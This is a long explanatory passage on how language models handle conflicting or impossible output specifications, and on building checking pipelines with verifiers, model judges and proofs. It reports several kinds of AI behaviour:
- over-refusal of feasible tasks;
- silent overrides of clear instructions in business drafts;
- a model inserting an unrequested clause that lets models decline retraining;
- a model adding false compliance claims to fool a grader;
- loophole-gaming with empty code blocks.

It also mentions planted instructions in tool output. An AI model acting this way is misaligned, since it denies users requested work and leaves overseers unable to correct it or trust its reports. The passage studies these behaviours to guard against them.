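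People can disagree about whether a text complies with an ambiguous specification. If "Hearth Three Hundred" counts as the product's name, the contradiction disappears. Word limits are ambiguous too, since "well-ventilated" could be one word or two. The prompts in Vasileva's benchmark define a word as anything between two spaces, so "state-of-the-art" counts as one. Even so, an audit found that 106 of 189 logic puzzles in the benchmark were ambiguous, with more than one correct solution, while the verifier accepted only one.

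Given the contradictory specification, a model can refuse openly, or write the notice and say which rule it broke. It can also change something without mentioning it, for example by calling the product "the Hearth heater". Models also refuse or make silent changes when the specification can be met in full. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes several responses to an instruction to give tactical advice and leave out values. A model might give the advice but openly object to the instruction, or override the instruction and withhold the advice. It might also appear to comply but reintroduce the values in strategic language, which is the only one of these responses that hides the departure from the instruction.

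### Tasks that no text can satisfy

Constraint Saturation Evaluation includes 444 impossible tasks, which Vasileva added to see which requirement models would drop. Some contain a direct contradiction, such as a ban on the letter "e" and a demand for the word "telephone". Others are impossible only because of the values chosen, such as a text of exactly three sentences whose first letters spell a five-letter word. Vasileva created 57 of the tasks by designing 19 types of contradiction and writing each for three topics. Nearly all the rest combine many requirements that cannot all be met. The paper's counts for these groups are slightly inconsistent.

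No answer passed every check on an impossible task, but some of the proofs of impossibility depend on an extra assumption. One pair of rules requires the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next, and forbids any word from appearing twice. Only a one-sentence text can satisfy both. Similarly, a short sentence followed by a long one satisfies both a rule that sentence lengths must alternate and a rule that they must keep rising. Vasileva found six answers that used this loophole.

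The program that screens the ordinary tasks makes the opposite mistake at least once, by rejecting a combination that is possible. It never combines a ban on repeated words with a requirement to include "This text contains exactly N words". The reason given is that the phrase forces repetition, but "Solar panels convert sunlight. This text contains exactly 10 words." meets both requirements. This mistake only narrows the benchmark, whereas a model given an impossible combination would be marked as failing.

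The table shows how often models kept each side of five conflicts, with the usual compliance rate for the same requirement across the benchmark.

| Requirement kept more often | Kept | Usual rate | Conflicting requirement | Kept | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 73–100% | 80% | Avoid a letter in those words | 0–7% | 51% |
| Use no digits | 84–91% | 83% | Include numbers or equations in digits | 0–4% | 34–66% |
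| Alternate short and long sentences | 56% | 38% | Make sentences steadily longer or shorter | 7% | 29% |
| Rank animals whose names all contain "r" | 33% | 36% | Avoid the letter "r" | 7% | 51% |
| Start each sentence with the previous one's last word | 62% | 30% | Never repeat a word | 2% | 28% |

Models still favored the named word when two to six compatible requirements were added to the conflict. They included the word 82% to 89% of the time and avoided the letter at most 4% of the time.

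Vasileva infers that including something concrete takes priority over avoiding something abstract, prohibitions over demands, and natural prose over imposed structure. The first two rules conflict. A simpler explanation, that models kept the requirement that is usually easier for them, fits the first three rows but not the animal ranking. For that ranking, Vasileva suggests that models keep whatever took more planning. But the animal ranking and the last row rest on three tasks each, and models met neither requirement in 60% of their answers to the animal tasks.

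In the larger impossible tasks, too, models usually met the easy requirements. They avoided a forbidden word in at least 90% of answers but hit an exact character count in at most 7%. A writer who leaves a conflict in a long specification can therefore expect exact lengths to be among the first requirements that models miss.

These scores do not show whether a model noticed the problem. An answer that explains why "telephone" cannot appear without an "e" is far more useful to the person who wrote the specification than an answer that ignores the ban, but both get the same score because both contain the word and the letter.

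### Refusing tasks that are possible

Models also refused tasks that they could have completed. Vasileva reports refusals as a share of the satisfiable tasks that each model failed. Multiplying this share by the model's failure rate gives refusals as a share of all satisfiable tasks.

| Model | Tasks failed | Refusals among failures | Refusals among all satisfiable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | about 50% | about 41% |
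| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77% | about 50% | about 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36% | 17% | about 6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88% | under 1% | under 1% |

Vasileva suggests that stronger models learn to tell an impossible task from a difficult one. The banned-letter results only partly support this. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, and in 443 of those cases it refused, declaring the task infeasible. The newer GPT-5.5 failed only 58 times, but 50 of those failures were also refusals. Llama 3.1 405B failed 511 times and never refused. Its answers look more cooperative, but its failures are harder to notice than mistaken refusals, because a text with one forbidden letter can look correct.

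Safety systems cause a different kind of refusal. Anthropic's filter blocked 340 of the 4,527 prompts sent to Claude 4.7 Opus, and Vasileva excluded these from the scores.

A low refusal rate doesn't show that a model did what the user asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests, but it had the highest rate of silent changes in a recent test of business writing.

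### Changes that the model does not mention

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear, lawful work orders from 12 business areas. The orders included drafting negotiated payment terms and an HR policy. A model could follow the order or suggest changes separately from the draft. A draft counted as a silent override if it weakened or altered the instruction without flagging the change.

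| Model | Silent overrides |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

These rates use all 145 prompts as the denominator. Counting only completed cases raises them to 46.3% for Opus 5.5 and 35.8% for Fable 5.2, which implies that about 11 results were missing for Opus and 25 for Fable. On legal prompts, the Claude models overrode 70.8% of instructions and the other models 19.9%. On one group of HR prompts, the rates were 66.7% and 5.1%. Each area has only about a dozen prompts, so its Claude figure is based on roughly 25 drafts.

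The gap between the Claude models and the rest is far too large to be chance, but how to interpret it depends on how overrides were graded. AlShikh's abstract defines an override but does not state who or what applied the definition. Suppose a user asks for payment within 90 days and the draft adds "unless the law requires earlier payment". One grader might call this a silent weakening and another competent drafting. The higher rate for other models on legal prompts may partly reflect such cases. AlShikh also has a commercial interest in the result. MIT Technology Review's speaker profile, *Waseem AlShikh*, identifies him as co-founder and chief technology officer of Writer, which sells AI systems to large companies and has its own family of language models.

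AlShikh then challenged the Claude models over 65 of the overrides in four-turn conversations. In 75.4% of cases the model admitted substituting its own judgement, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. But Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A model pressed to explain itself generates a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches what caused the edit.

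An anecdote in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) shows both the harm a silent change can do and the difficulty of finding the cause. Lundqvist asked Opus 5.5 to help produce training documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction, "even in extreme cases". Opus 5.5 wrote instructions for generating the documents and included a clause allowing a model to decline changes it found abhorrent. The experiment failed, as training produced no consent to objectionable retraining at any dose, and Lundqvist found the clause only afterwards. When pressed, Opus 5.5 said that Lundqvist had not asked for the clause and that its notes recorded no reason for it, then offered a guess.

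Similar complaints, mostly about machine-learning work, had spread in late November. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that Anthropic denied degrading such answers while serving them and attributed the behaviour to overcaution. It also acknowledged limiting some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training. Anthropic's response predates AlShikh's paper and concerned different tasks, so it is not a response to the paper.

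Users had some reason for suspicion, because the developer can also cause a silent change. Breunig recounts that Anthropic gave the earlier Claude Fable 5 safeguards that made it less effective at some machine-learning work without telling the user, and abandoned the practice after criticism. A deliberate limit, an overcautious habit and a mistake can all weaken a draft in the same way, so a user who sees only the draft can't tell which one caused it.

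The problem is not confined to Claude. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes cases in which models departed from a task, such as summarising a document, because of what the document claimed. In one example, a model reasoned at length that its source was fabricated propaganda, then wrote a summary that did not reflect the source. A prompt designed to prevent such departures did not work reliably, and GPT-4o, now an old model, still produced what the paper calls silent inversions. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such departures happen.

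### Departing from instructions, with and without notice

There is a reasonable case for letting models depart from instructions, because following an ordinary business instruction too eagerly can hurt people who never see the prompt. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) found that telling a model to prioritise profit or shareholder value led it to suppress inconvenient information, although the instruction never mentioned ignoring safety. The effect remained, at 5.4 percentage points, when the instruction listed concrete costs on both sides. If the manufacturer's system message told a model to prioritise profit, the model might leave the fires out of a recall notice, but it would be right to include them.

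This argument supports departing from the instruction but not hiding the departure. The model could mention the fires in the draft and add a note explaining that they are in the test report. This would protect customers equally well, and the manufacturer could see what had happened. Hidden changes are also risky because a model often lacks the context to judge whether a change is appropriate. For example, a payment term may look one-sided even though two companies' lawyers spent a month agreeing on it, and the model has no access to that history. The person who signs the contract is responsible for its wording, and can't correct a change without knowing about it.

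Flagging everything also causes problems. Comments on every word choice would make the important ones hard to find, and a note in the wrong place can break a required format. Vasileva's audit found essays that avoided a banned letter but were followed by a note about it that contained the letter. In a few cases, such as a request for help with a weapon, explaining what the model left out could help the user get around the refusal, but the model can still refuse openly without giving details. For ordinary work, it makes sense to flag every substantive change in a place separate from the output.

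### Whose instructions come first

Requirements can also conflict because they come from different people. The developer of the manufacturer's software writes standing rules in the system message, an employee types a request, and a tool retrieves the laboratory's report. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a ranking from earlier research that puts the system message first, the user's request second and tool output last. Tool output ranks last because it may contain text from anyone, including an attacker.

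Models do not always follow this ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, reports average compliance of 84.6% when the system message conflicted with the user, and 69.6% when the user conflicted with a tool's output. Several models were better at resisting unauthorised actions than at resisting planted instructions to change the language or facts of a response. This is a particular concern for output specifications because a stray instruction in the laboratory's report could alter the notice without triggering any suspicious action.

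Averages also hide large differences between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models using conflicts over format, wording and style that a program could check. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but a simple readout of its internal state predicted which instruction it would follow. Altering that state raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%, though on only four conflicts. At least for this model, low compliance was therefore partly due to the priority it gave the system message, rather than an inability to follow it.

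A model may also fail to notice a conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a way to distinguish this failure from noticing the conflict but resolving it wrongly. In its example, the system message allows only English, and the user asks for the previous response in French. One test measures whether the model replies in English, another has the model judge whether the request conflicts with its instructions, and a third has it judge whether its reply broke them. A model that recognises the conflict and still replies in French needs a different remedy from one that misses it.

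### Writing a specification that a model can meet

The simplest way to show that a specification's requirements are compatible is to write one compliant output by hand. Even a hundred failed attempts by a model would not prove that they conflict. Arithmetic catches many contradictions before anyone writes an example. For example, Vasileva's screening program rejects a specification for a 50-word text with six sentences of at least ten words each, because the sentences would need at least 60 words. Checking the requirements in pairs would miss this conflict, since any two of the three are compatible.

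The test also has to cover inputs that the specification doesn't handle well. The recall notice worked until a product had digits in its name. It would also fail for a heater whose surface causes burns without a fire, because none of the five permitted hazards fits. A mask would force the model to choose one anyway. A test report with only two findings may not support a 120-word summary, so a model might pad it with claims that aren't in the report.

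For conflicts the writer can foresee, an explicit exception works better than a general ranking. "The ban on digits does not apply to the product's name" makes the specification satisfiable again, and a verifier can apply the same exception. For other conflicts, the prompt can state an order of priority, such as accurate facts first, then the safety warnings, then length. It should also tell the model whether to ask or proceed when something is unclear. However, *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks delegated to AI agents, found that instructions about when to ask for clarification were among those that models violated most, although GPT 6 Astra violated only 1.1% of them.

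The model also needs a permitted way to report a requirement it cannot meet. The manufacturer's schema could allow either a notice or a report that names the requirement and gives a reason. If the schema allowed only notices, a mask would leave the model no other valid output, even when it could not meet a requirement. The developer decides what the report must contain, unlike with the separate refusal field that some services provide.

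A model may overuse this option, as GPT-5.2's mistaken refusals suggest. The manufacturer can measure this by mixing specifications it knows are possible with ones it knows are impossible, and counting false reports and missed contradictions separately. A program can also confirm a specific reason, such as "the product's name contains digits".

None of this will catch a model that changes a term without reporting it. If a contract must say "within 90 days of delivery", the specification should require that exact phrase so that a verifier can check for it. A person should still read the surrounding text for added conditions.

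## Checking, repairing and regenerating outputs

A text search is enough to check for one exact phrase in a contract, but the recall notice has seven requirements of different kinds, so the manufacturer needs a pipeline that combines programs, model judges and people. It has four steps:

1. Split the specification into separate requirements.
2. Assign each requirement to a verifier, a model judge or a person.
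3. Check the finished output.
4. Accept the output, repair it, generate a new one, or escalate it to a person.

For the recall notice, the second and fourth steps might look like this:

| Requirement | Check | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| JSON with four fields | schema validator | generate again |
| hazard from the fixed list | comparison that ignores capitals | fix the capitals, or choose the hazard again |
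| 120 to 150 words | word count | shorten or extend the summary |
| two exact phrases | text search | restore the missing phrase |
| no digits in the summary | character search | write the number in words |
| calm tone | model judge | reword the sentence that the judge names |
| claims supported by the test report | model judge, then a person | correct or remove the claim |

The last requirement covers several decisions, because a notice might make ten factual claims. A judge that answers a single question about all ten can easily miss an error, so it is safer to list the claims and compare each with the test report. The programs should run before the judge because they take very little compute, and if a summary fails their checks, the model has to rewrite it anyway, so there is no point in judging its tone yet.

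In the earlier example, notice A passes every check, and an employee confirms its facts before the manufacturer publishes it. Notice B has a 163-word summary, so the software prompts the model to cut at least 13 words. In notice C, the character search finds "3 of 20", and the software prompts the model to write the number in words. The judge then flags a claim about injuries, which the laboratory never mentioned, and the model removes it. If a notice still fails after a few attempts, an employee takes over with a list of what went wrong.

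### How often an accepted output is bad

A checker can reject a good output or accept a bad one. Suppose it passes 95% of the notices that meet the specification and 10% of those that don't. The table shows what happens to 1,000 notices from two generators, one that meets the specification 60% of the time and one that meets it 10% of the time.

| | 60% comply | 10% comply |
|---|---|---|
| Good notices accepted | 570 of 600 | 95 of 100 |
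| Bad notices accepted | 40 of 400 | 90 of 900 |
| All notices accepted | 610 | 185 |
| Bad share of accepted notices | 6.6% | 48.6% |

The checker is the same in both columns, yet its approval means far less in the second. Write p for the generator's compliance rate, t for the share of good outputs that the checker passes, and f for the share of bad outputs that it passes. Then:

bad share of accepted outputs = f(1 − p) ÷ [tp + f(1 − p)]

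*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, derives this formula for a checker that never rejects a right answer and proves that the risk rises as the generator gets weaker. For the weaker generator, the checker would have to pass only about 0.7% of bad notices, instead of 10%, to bring the share of bad notices among those accepted down to 6.6%. How far anyone can trust an accepted output therefore depends as much on the generator's compliance rate as on the checker's error rates.

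A checker's error rates can also change when the generator changes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that the share of wrong programs passing a coding benchmark's standard tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this share closely tracked the model's ability. A likely reason is that stronger models make subtler mistakes. If the manufacturer replaced its generator, which complied 60% of the time, with one that complied 80% of the time, but the checker now passed 31% of bad notices instead of 10%, the bad share of accepted notices would rise slightly, from 6.6% to 7.5%.

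Checks that produce a score are easier to adjust than pass-or-fail tests, which have no threshold to reset. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models that Iyengar examined passed wrong answers from a stronger generator more often than those from a weaker one. The difference disappeared after Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that the same share of right answers passed. With either kind of check, the manufacturer should measure the error rates again whenever it changes the model, using a sample of notices that people have graded, including some that the checker rejected.

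### Trying again

Resampling is the simplest response to a failure. If every attempt has the same chance p of complying, attempts are independent, and the checker is perfect, then:

chance of at least one compliant output in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 10%, five attempts succeed 41% of the time. As in rejection sampling, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is ten here. With an imperfect checker, some attempts end in the acceptance of a bad output. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this case, in which s is the share of all outputs that the checker accepts, or tp + f(1 − p):

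chance of ending with a compliant output = (tp ÷ s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

For the weaker generator in the example, the results are:

| Maximum attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that passes 95% of good and 10% of bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% |
| 20 | 88% | 50% |
| unlimited | 100% | 51% |

More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but the accepted output is still good only 51% of the time.

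The formulas are also accurate only if every specification is equally hard. Suppose half of the manufacturer's notices have a 90% chance of complying on each attempt and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is 50%, so the formulas predict 97% success within five attempts and an average of two attempts per success. The true figures are 70% and 5.6 attempts, because the hard notices keep failing. In Iyengar's data, Llama 3 8B solved maths problems on an average of 27% of attempts. With that average, the formula predicts that ten attempts would solve 96% of problems, but the rates for individual problems give only 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

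Vasileva found a similar shortfall when three models made five attempts at each prompt from Constraint Saturation Evaluation. A prompt counted as a success if any attempt met every requirement. The table gives the largest gain over a single attempt, in percentage points.

| Model | Measured gain | Gain if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 | 53 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 22 | 54 |
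| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 | 51 |

Resampling produced a little over two-fifths of the predicted gain. The five texts were nearly always different from one another, but the new texts failed again. Vasileva concludes that whether a given prompt fails is largely fixed from one attempt to the next. Failures could still be nearly independent across the requirements within one output.

If three notices in a row break the same rule, a fourth from the same prompt will probably break it too. The manufacturer would do better to change the prompt, look for a contradiction in the specification or hand the notice to an employee.

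A cap on attempts also limits false acceptances. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that when wrong answers are penalized, extra attempts soon bring smaller benefits and then do more harm than good. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and the hard tasks that remain produce more false acceptances. Suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of complying for half of the notices and a 1% chance for the other half, with the same imperfect checker as before. With one attempt per notice, 11% of the accepted notices are bad, and with up to ten attempts, 38% are. Nearly every notice that reaches a fifth attempt is a hard one, and about 91% of the notices accepted from then on are bad.

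How strict a checker should be depends on what happens after a rejection. In Iyengar's data, an AI agent fixed 32.5% of a set of software faults in one attempt. When a model judge had to approve each fix, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. The best choice was no judge with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter threshold with four or more. By contrast, the manufacturer can use a strict checker for the recall notice from the start, because an employee can write the notice if the software fails to produce an acceptable one.

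### Repairing part of an output

Repair revises a rejected output instead of generating a new one. In Vasileva's test of self-correction, three models received their own answers and a request to check and revise them. The share of answers that met every requirement did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus, but rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Vasileva suggests that a second pass fixes borderline answers, which would help the least reliable model most. Some of DeepSeek's gain may have come from having another chance to add the answer tags it often left out. A few second passes failed to run, so the comparison is approximate.

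The models in that test had to find their own mistakes. A verifier can do this for them, and a specific message such as "the summary has 163 words and the limit is 150" is more useful to a model than a request to check everything. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) tested this approach on code. After each failure, the next prompt repeated the original instruction and listed the unmet requirements, and compliance improved substantially over several rounds.

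A repair can also break something that was right. To shorten notice B, the model might delete the last sentence, which contains "Contact the retailer". Removing the claim about injuries from notice C could take the summary below 120 words. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) reports that regenerating a whole response from feedback often causes such losses. Its method changes only the parts that failed.

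Suppose a notice fails one of its seven requirements, and a repair fixes that one 80% of the time but has a 5% chance of breaking each of the other six. The repaired notice then meets all seven with probability 0.8 × 0.95⁶, or 59%. If the model meets each requirement 95% of the time when it writes a new notice from scratch, the new notice meets all seven 70% of the time, so regenerating is better. If the repair has only a 1% chance of breaking each of the others, it succeeds 75% of the time, and repairing is better. This comparison overstates regeneration's success rate, since a notice that has already failed is more likely than average to be hard to get right.

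The manufacturer can reduce the damage by sending the model only the summary, so that it can't change the other three fields. Ordinary software can make some repairs without a model, such as changing "electric Shock" to "electric shock". After any change to the summary, every check on it has to run again, including the judge's, because a sentence that is now short enough may no longer be calm or accurate. If the repaired version meets fewer requirements than the old one, the software should restore the old one.

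### How far to trust a model judge

Programs can check five of the recall notice's requirements almost without error, so most of the risk lies in the two that need judgement. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu and colleagues had three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, grade the same responses to the rubric tasks. A model's pass rate differed by 7.1 points on average between the most lenient judge and the strictest. The judges ranked the fourteen models almost identically, which is reassuring for comparing models, but the manufacturer needs to know whether one particular notice is acceptable.

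For individual items, each pair of judges agreed 93% to 94% of the time. That sounds high, but about 90% of items passed under any judge, so two judges who passed items at random at those rates would agree about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The three pairs of judges had kappas between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Even the pair that agreed most differed on about one judged item in 18. One of the judges, GPT-OSS 120B, was also among the models graded. It scored its own outputs 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did, but the gap was larger for two unrelated weak models, so Xu and colleagues see no clear sign that it favoured its own outputs.

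Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, so they also have to be compared with people. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design tasks, made this comparison on 852 decisions, each about a single criterion. A judge agreed with a person 89.9% of the time on average, and two people agreed with each other 89.6% of the time, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.75. The judge did less well in *BLUEX v2* (2026), which grades written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. Over 200 decisions, two people reached a kappa of 0.82 with each other, while the judge reached 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other.

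The direction of a judge's mistakes also matters, because false acceptances put bad notices into print. The judge in *BLUEX v2* erred mostly by passing answers that people had failed. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found the same tendency in four judges that assessed 50 responses to medical questions. The judges passed 10 to 16 responses that clinician review had failed and failed only 1 to 4 that it had passed. This evidence is weak, because the sample was small and the study measured leniency against the stricter of its clinicians, which makes any judge look more lenient. It is still a reason to check a judge for leniency.

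Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) focused on difficult decisions in *RubricEval*, where two people labelled 506 cases on which model judges had disagreed. When four strong judges all agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they were split, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, and the best single judge, OpenAI's o3, was right 79.9% of the time. Everyday decisions are probably easier, since these cases came from disagreements.

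Pan and colleagues also built a larger set of hard cases, on which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 56%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.1 scored 72%, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and o3 85%. The o3 score deserves less weight because o3 helped to produce the labels for that set. In a sample from the full benchmark, people agreed with the labels 85% of the time, so small differences near the top mean little. Newer judges will probably do better, but the wide range of scores suggests that a model can be capable at other tasks and still judge poorly.

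A judge's accuracy depends heavily on how it is prompted. Pan and colleagues compared asking about one requirement per call with asking about the whole checklist at once. They also compared asking for only a verdict with asking for written reasoning first. The table gives the accuracy of two judges, where guessing again scores 50%.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, no reasoning | 63.4% | 61.0% |
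| Whole checklist, with reasoning | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One requirement, no reasoning | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One requirement, with reasoning | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Judges also agreed more closely when they made each decision separately and with reasoning. On one set of responses, three judges' pass rates ranged from 55% to 80% with the quickest method and from 62% to 74% with the most careful one. In *COMPLEXIF*, each judge graded all of a task's judged items in one call, so separate calls might remove some of the disagreement there. For the recall notice, two extra calls cost little compared with a mistaken recall.

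Pan and colleagues found that judges had particular trouble with format and suggest checking it with rules instead. GPT-4o correctly judged whether items came in the required order only 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues likewise recommend using programs to check format and judges to check everything else.

### When more judges help

Judges that agree are usually right, so the manufacturer could accept a notice when several judges all approve it and send disputed notices to an employee. The three judges in *COMPLEXIF* were unanimous on 90.2% of items. If that rate applied to each of the notice's two judged requirements, and disputes arose independently, about 19% of notices would go to an employee.

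Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Iyengar analysed eight judges' verdicts on wrong answers to competition maths problems and found that a third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on a set of hard science questions, the extra calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 16 candidate answers to choose from, final accuracy rose by 3.3 points.

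A majority vote reinforces the verdict that most judges would already give. Whether acceptance rates rise or fall, the vote improves the quality of accepted outputs only if it multiplies the rate for good outputs by a larger factor than the rate for bad ones. For the maths problems, the factors were 1.03 for right answers and 1.05 for wrong ones, so the vote slightly lowered the quality of accepted answers. The manufacturer can estimate both factors from a small graded sample before paying for more judges.

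Even a poor judge can look effective when the generator is good. If the generator meets a requirement 95% of the time, a single judge as accurate as the one in the maths test lowers the share of bad outputs from 5% to 2.8%. The judge cuts that share by less than half, and the final figure is low mostly because the generator rarely fails.

### Outputs that pass without serving the purpose

A verifier gives the same verdict on the same output every time, but that verdict can be wrong. Vasileva audited about 56,000 failures from an earlier version of the benchmark with 30 requirement types and found that 10.2% of them were verifier errors. Nearly two-thirds of these errors occurred because a model had added a note after a correct answer. In others, a program counted the full stop in "1." as the end of a sentence, or the asterisks around bold letters as part of the text. Programs that checked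 simple conditions, such as whether a word appeared, had no such errors.

Someone has to read the outputs that passed to find bad ones the program accepted, because an audit of failures can find only good outputs it rejected. Vasileva also read the passes, and the most common loophole involved a requirement for an exact number of code blocks, which are passages marked so that software displays them as code. In 82.4% of the passes, models had written the markers with nothing between them. The share ranged from about half for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to all for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The paper describes this verifier as requiring blocks with content, so the program did not match its description.

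The empty code blocks may be a reasonable response to the prompts, though Vasileva treats them as a mechanical shortcut that models take when they face many requirements. The prompts asked for short texts on general topics, such as renewable energy, that had no code to display, and an empty block may be the least disruptive way to satisfy a pointless rule. The same output would be useless in a programming tutorial, but the verifier would pass it in both cases because it counts markers without checking whether they serve their purpose.

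The checks on the recall notice have similar loopholes. "Stop using this heater if you see flames" contains the required phrase but tells customers to stop only if they see flames. A model can reach 120 words by repeating the warning. A search for the characters 0 to 9 misses a superscript "²" and the wide digits that some Asian typefaces use.

Each of these can be fixed, for example by requiring a full stop straight after the phrase, but closing known loopholes does not reveal the next one. It is more systematic to write test cases for the verifier before using it, including good notices in unusual formats that it should accept and useless notices that technically follow the rules but that it should reject. A judge can then assess whether the notice would lead a reader to stop using the heater, which is what the phrase was meant to achieve.

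### Checks that have already shaped the output

A passing result is weaker evidence when the software has generated outputs until one passed. Suppose the model cannot meet a specification and the checker passes 10% of bad outputs at random. A single attempt has a 10% chance of a false acceptance, and allowing up to ten attempts raises it to 65%. The accepted output looks the same in both cases, so the pipeline should record how many attempts came before it. *Mining or Synthesis?* describes the same effect in training data, where drawing many samples lets through flawed solutions that would rarely pass if only a few were drawn.

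Repair also makes a pass less reliable as evidence, because the model is shown the faults that the checker found. It may fix a fault or just reword the output so that the checker no longer flags it. Training on a check gives a model many more chances to learn such wording. One model, for example, added claims of full compliance to its answers to get a better score from a grader. Once a check has been used to select or repair an output, or to train the model, a pass mostly shows that this process produced an output the check accepts.

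A check's approval loses value when the check is also used to guide repairs. A held-out check avoids this because it plays no part in producing the output. The manufacturer could use one judge to guide repairs and another, with differently worded criteria, to make the final decision. If the final judge rejects a notice, the software should send it to an employee without passing the reasons back to the model, because that feedback would make the final judge another guide for repairs.

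A second model is only partly independent, since judges often accept the same wrong answers. The strongest held-out check for the recall notice is therefore to have an employee compare a random sample of accepted notices with their test reports. If the employee reads 100 notices and finds no bad ones, the true rate of bad notices is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean notices. If the employee finds errors, the manufacturer should use them to improve the pipeline, then measure the result on a fresh sample.

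## Checking code with tests and machine-checked proofs

Programs can check much more about code than about a recall notice. They can run the code and, for some properties, check a proof that the property holds for every input.

### A sorting function that loses readings

Suppose the heater manufacturer asks a model for a function that sorts a laboratory's temperature readings from lowest to highest, and the model writes this in Python:

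```python
def sort_readings(readings: list[float]) -> list[float]:
    return sorted(set(readings))
```

The `set` function removes repeated values. Given readings of 60, 60, 60 and 90 degrees, `sort_readings` returns only 60 and 90, and the median rises from 60 to 75. The manufacturer's tests use the lists `[3, 1, 2]`, `[70, 65]` and `[]`. None of these lists repeats a number, so the function passes every test.

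| Check | What it establishes | Result for this function |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | the text is a valid program | pass |
| Type check | values have the declared types, here a list of numbers in and a list of numbers out | pass |
| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | the tool found none of the faults it looks for, such as a variable used before it has a value | pass |
| Tests | the results are right for the chosen inputs | pass |
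| Formal proof | a stated property holds for every input that the proof's assumptions cover | depends on the property |

A correct sorting function has to meet two conditions:

ordered: output[i] ≤ output[i + 1], for every position i that has a next one

permutation: count of v in the output = count of v in the input, for every number v

The tests check the order thoroughly enough, but they never check the permutation condition, which `sort_readings` violates. The order condition is weak on its own because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for each list of readings.

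Writing the conditions down also improves the tests. A program can generate thousands of random lists and check both conditions on each result, which would expose the lost readings almost immediately. These tests could still miss a fault that appears only in lists of more than a million readings.

### Why no checker works for every program

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no checking program can decide a non-trivial behavioural property for all programs. A behavioural property concerns what a program does, such as sorting correctly, rather than how it is written, such as having at most 50 lines. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

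This is because, if a checker could always tell whether a function sorts correctly, it could also tell whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case. For any program, we can write a function that first runs the program, ignores its result and then sorts the readings properly. This function sorts correctly only if the program stops, so checking the function would also determine whether the program stops.

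The theorem still allows a checker that sometimes gives no answer, and many static analysis tools work that way. It also allows a checker for proofs. If a model supplies a proof along with its function, the checker only has to confirm that each of a finite number of steps follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, without working out for itself whether the function sorts correctly. A model may fail to find a proof for a correct function. But no valid proof exists that `sort_readings` returns a permutation of its input, so a sound checker will reject every attempt.

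Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. With a sound proof checker, extra attempts only take more time, whereas with a model judge they also give bad outputs more chances to be accepted.

However, proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, a widely used proof language, that made a bogus short proof of the theorem appear to pass. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the next release candidate included a fix.

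### Proofs about existing software

Until recently, formal proof took too much expert work for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

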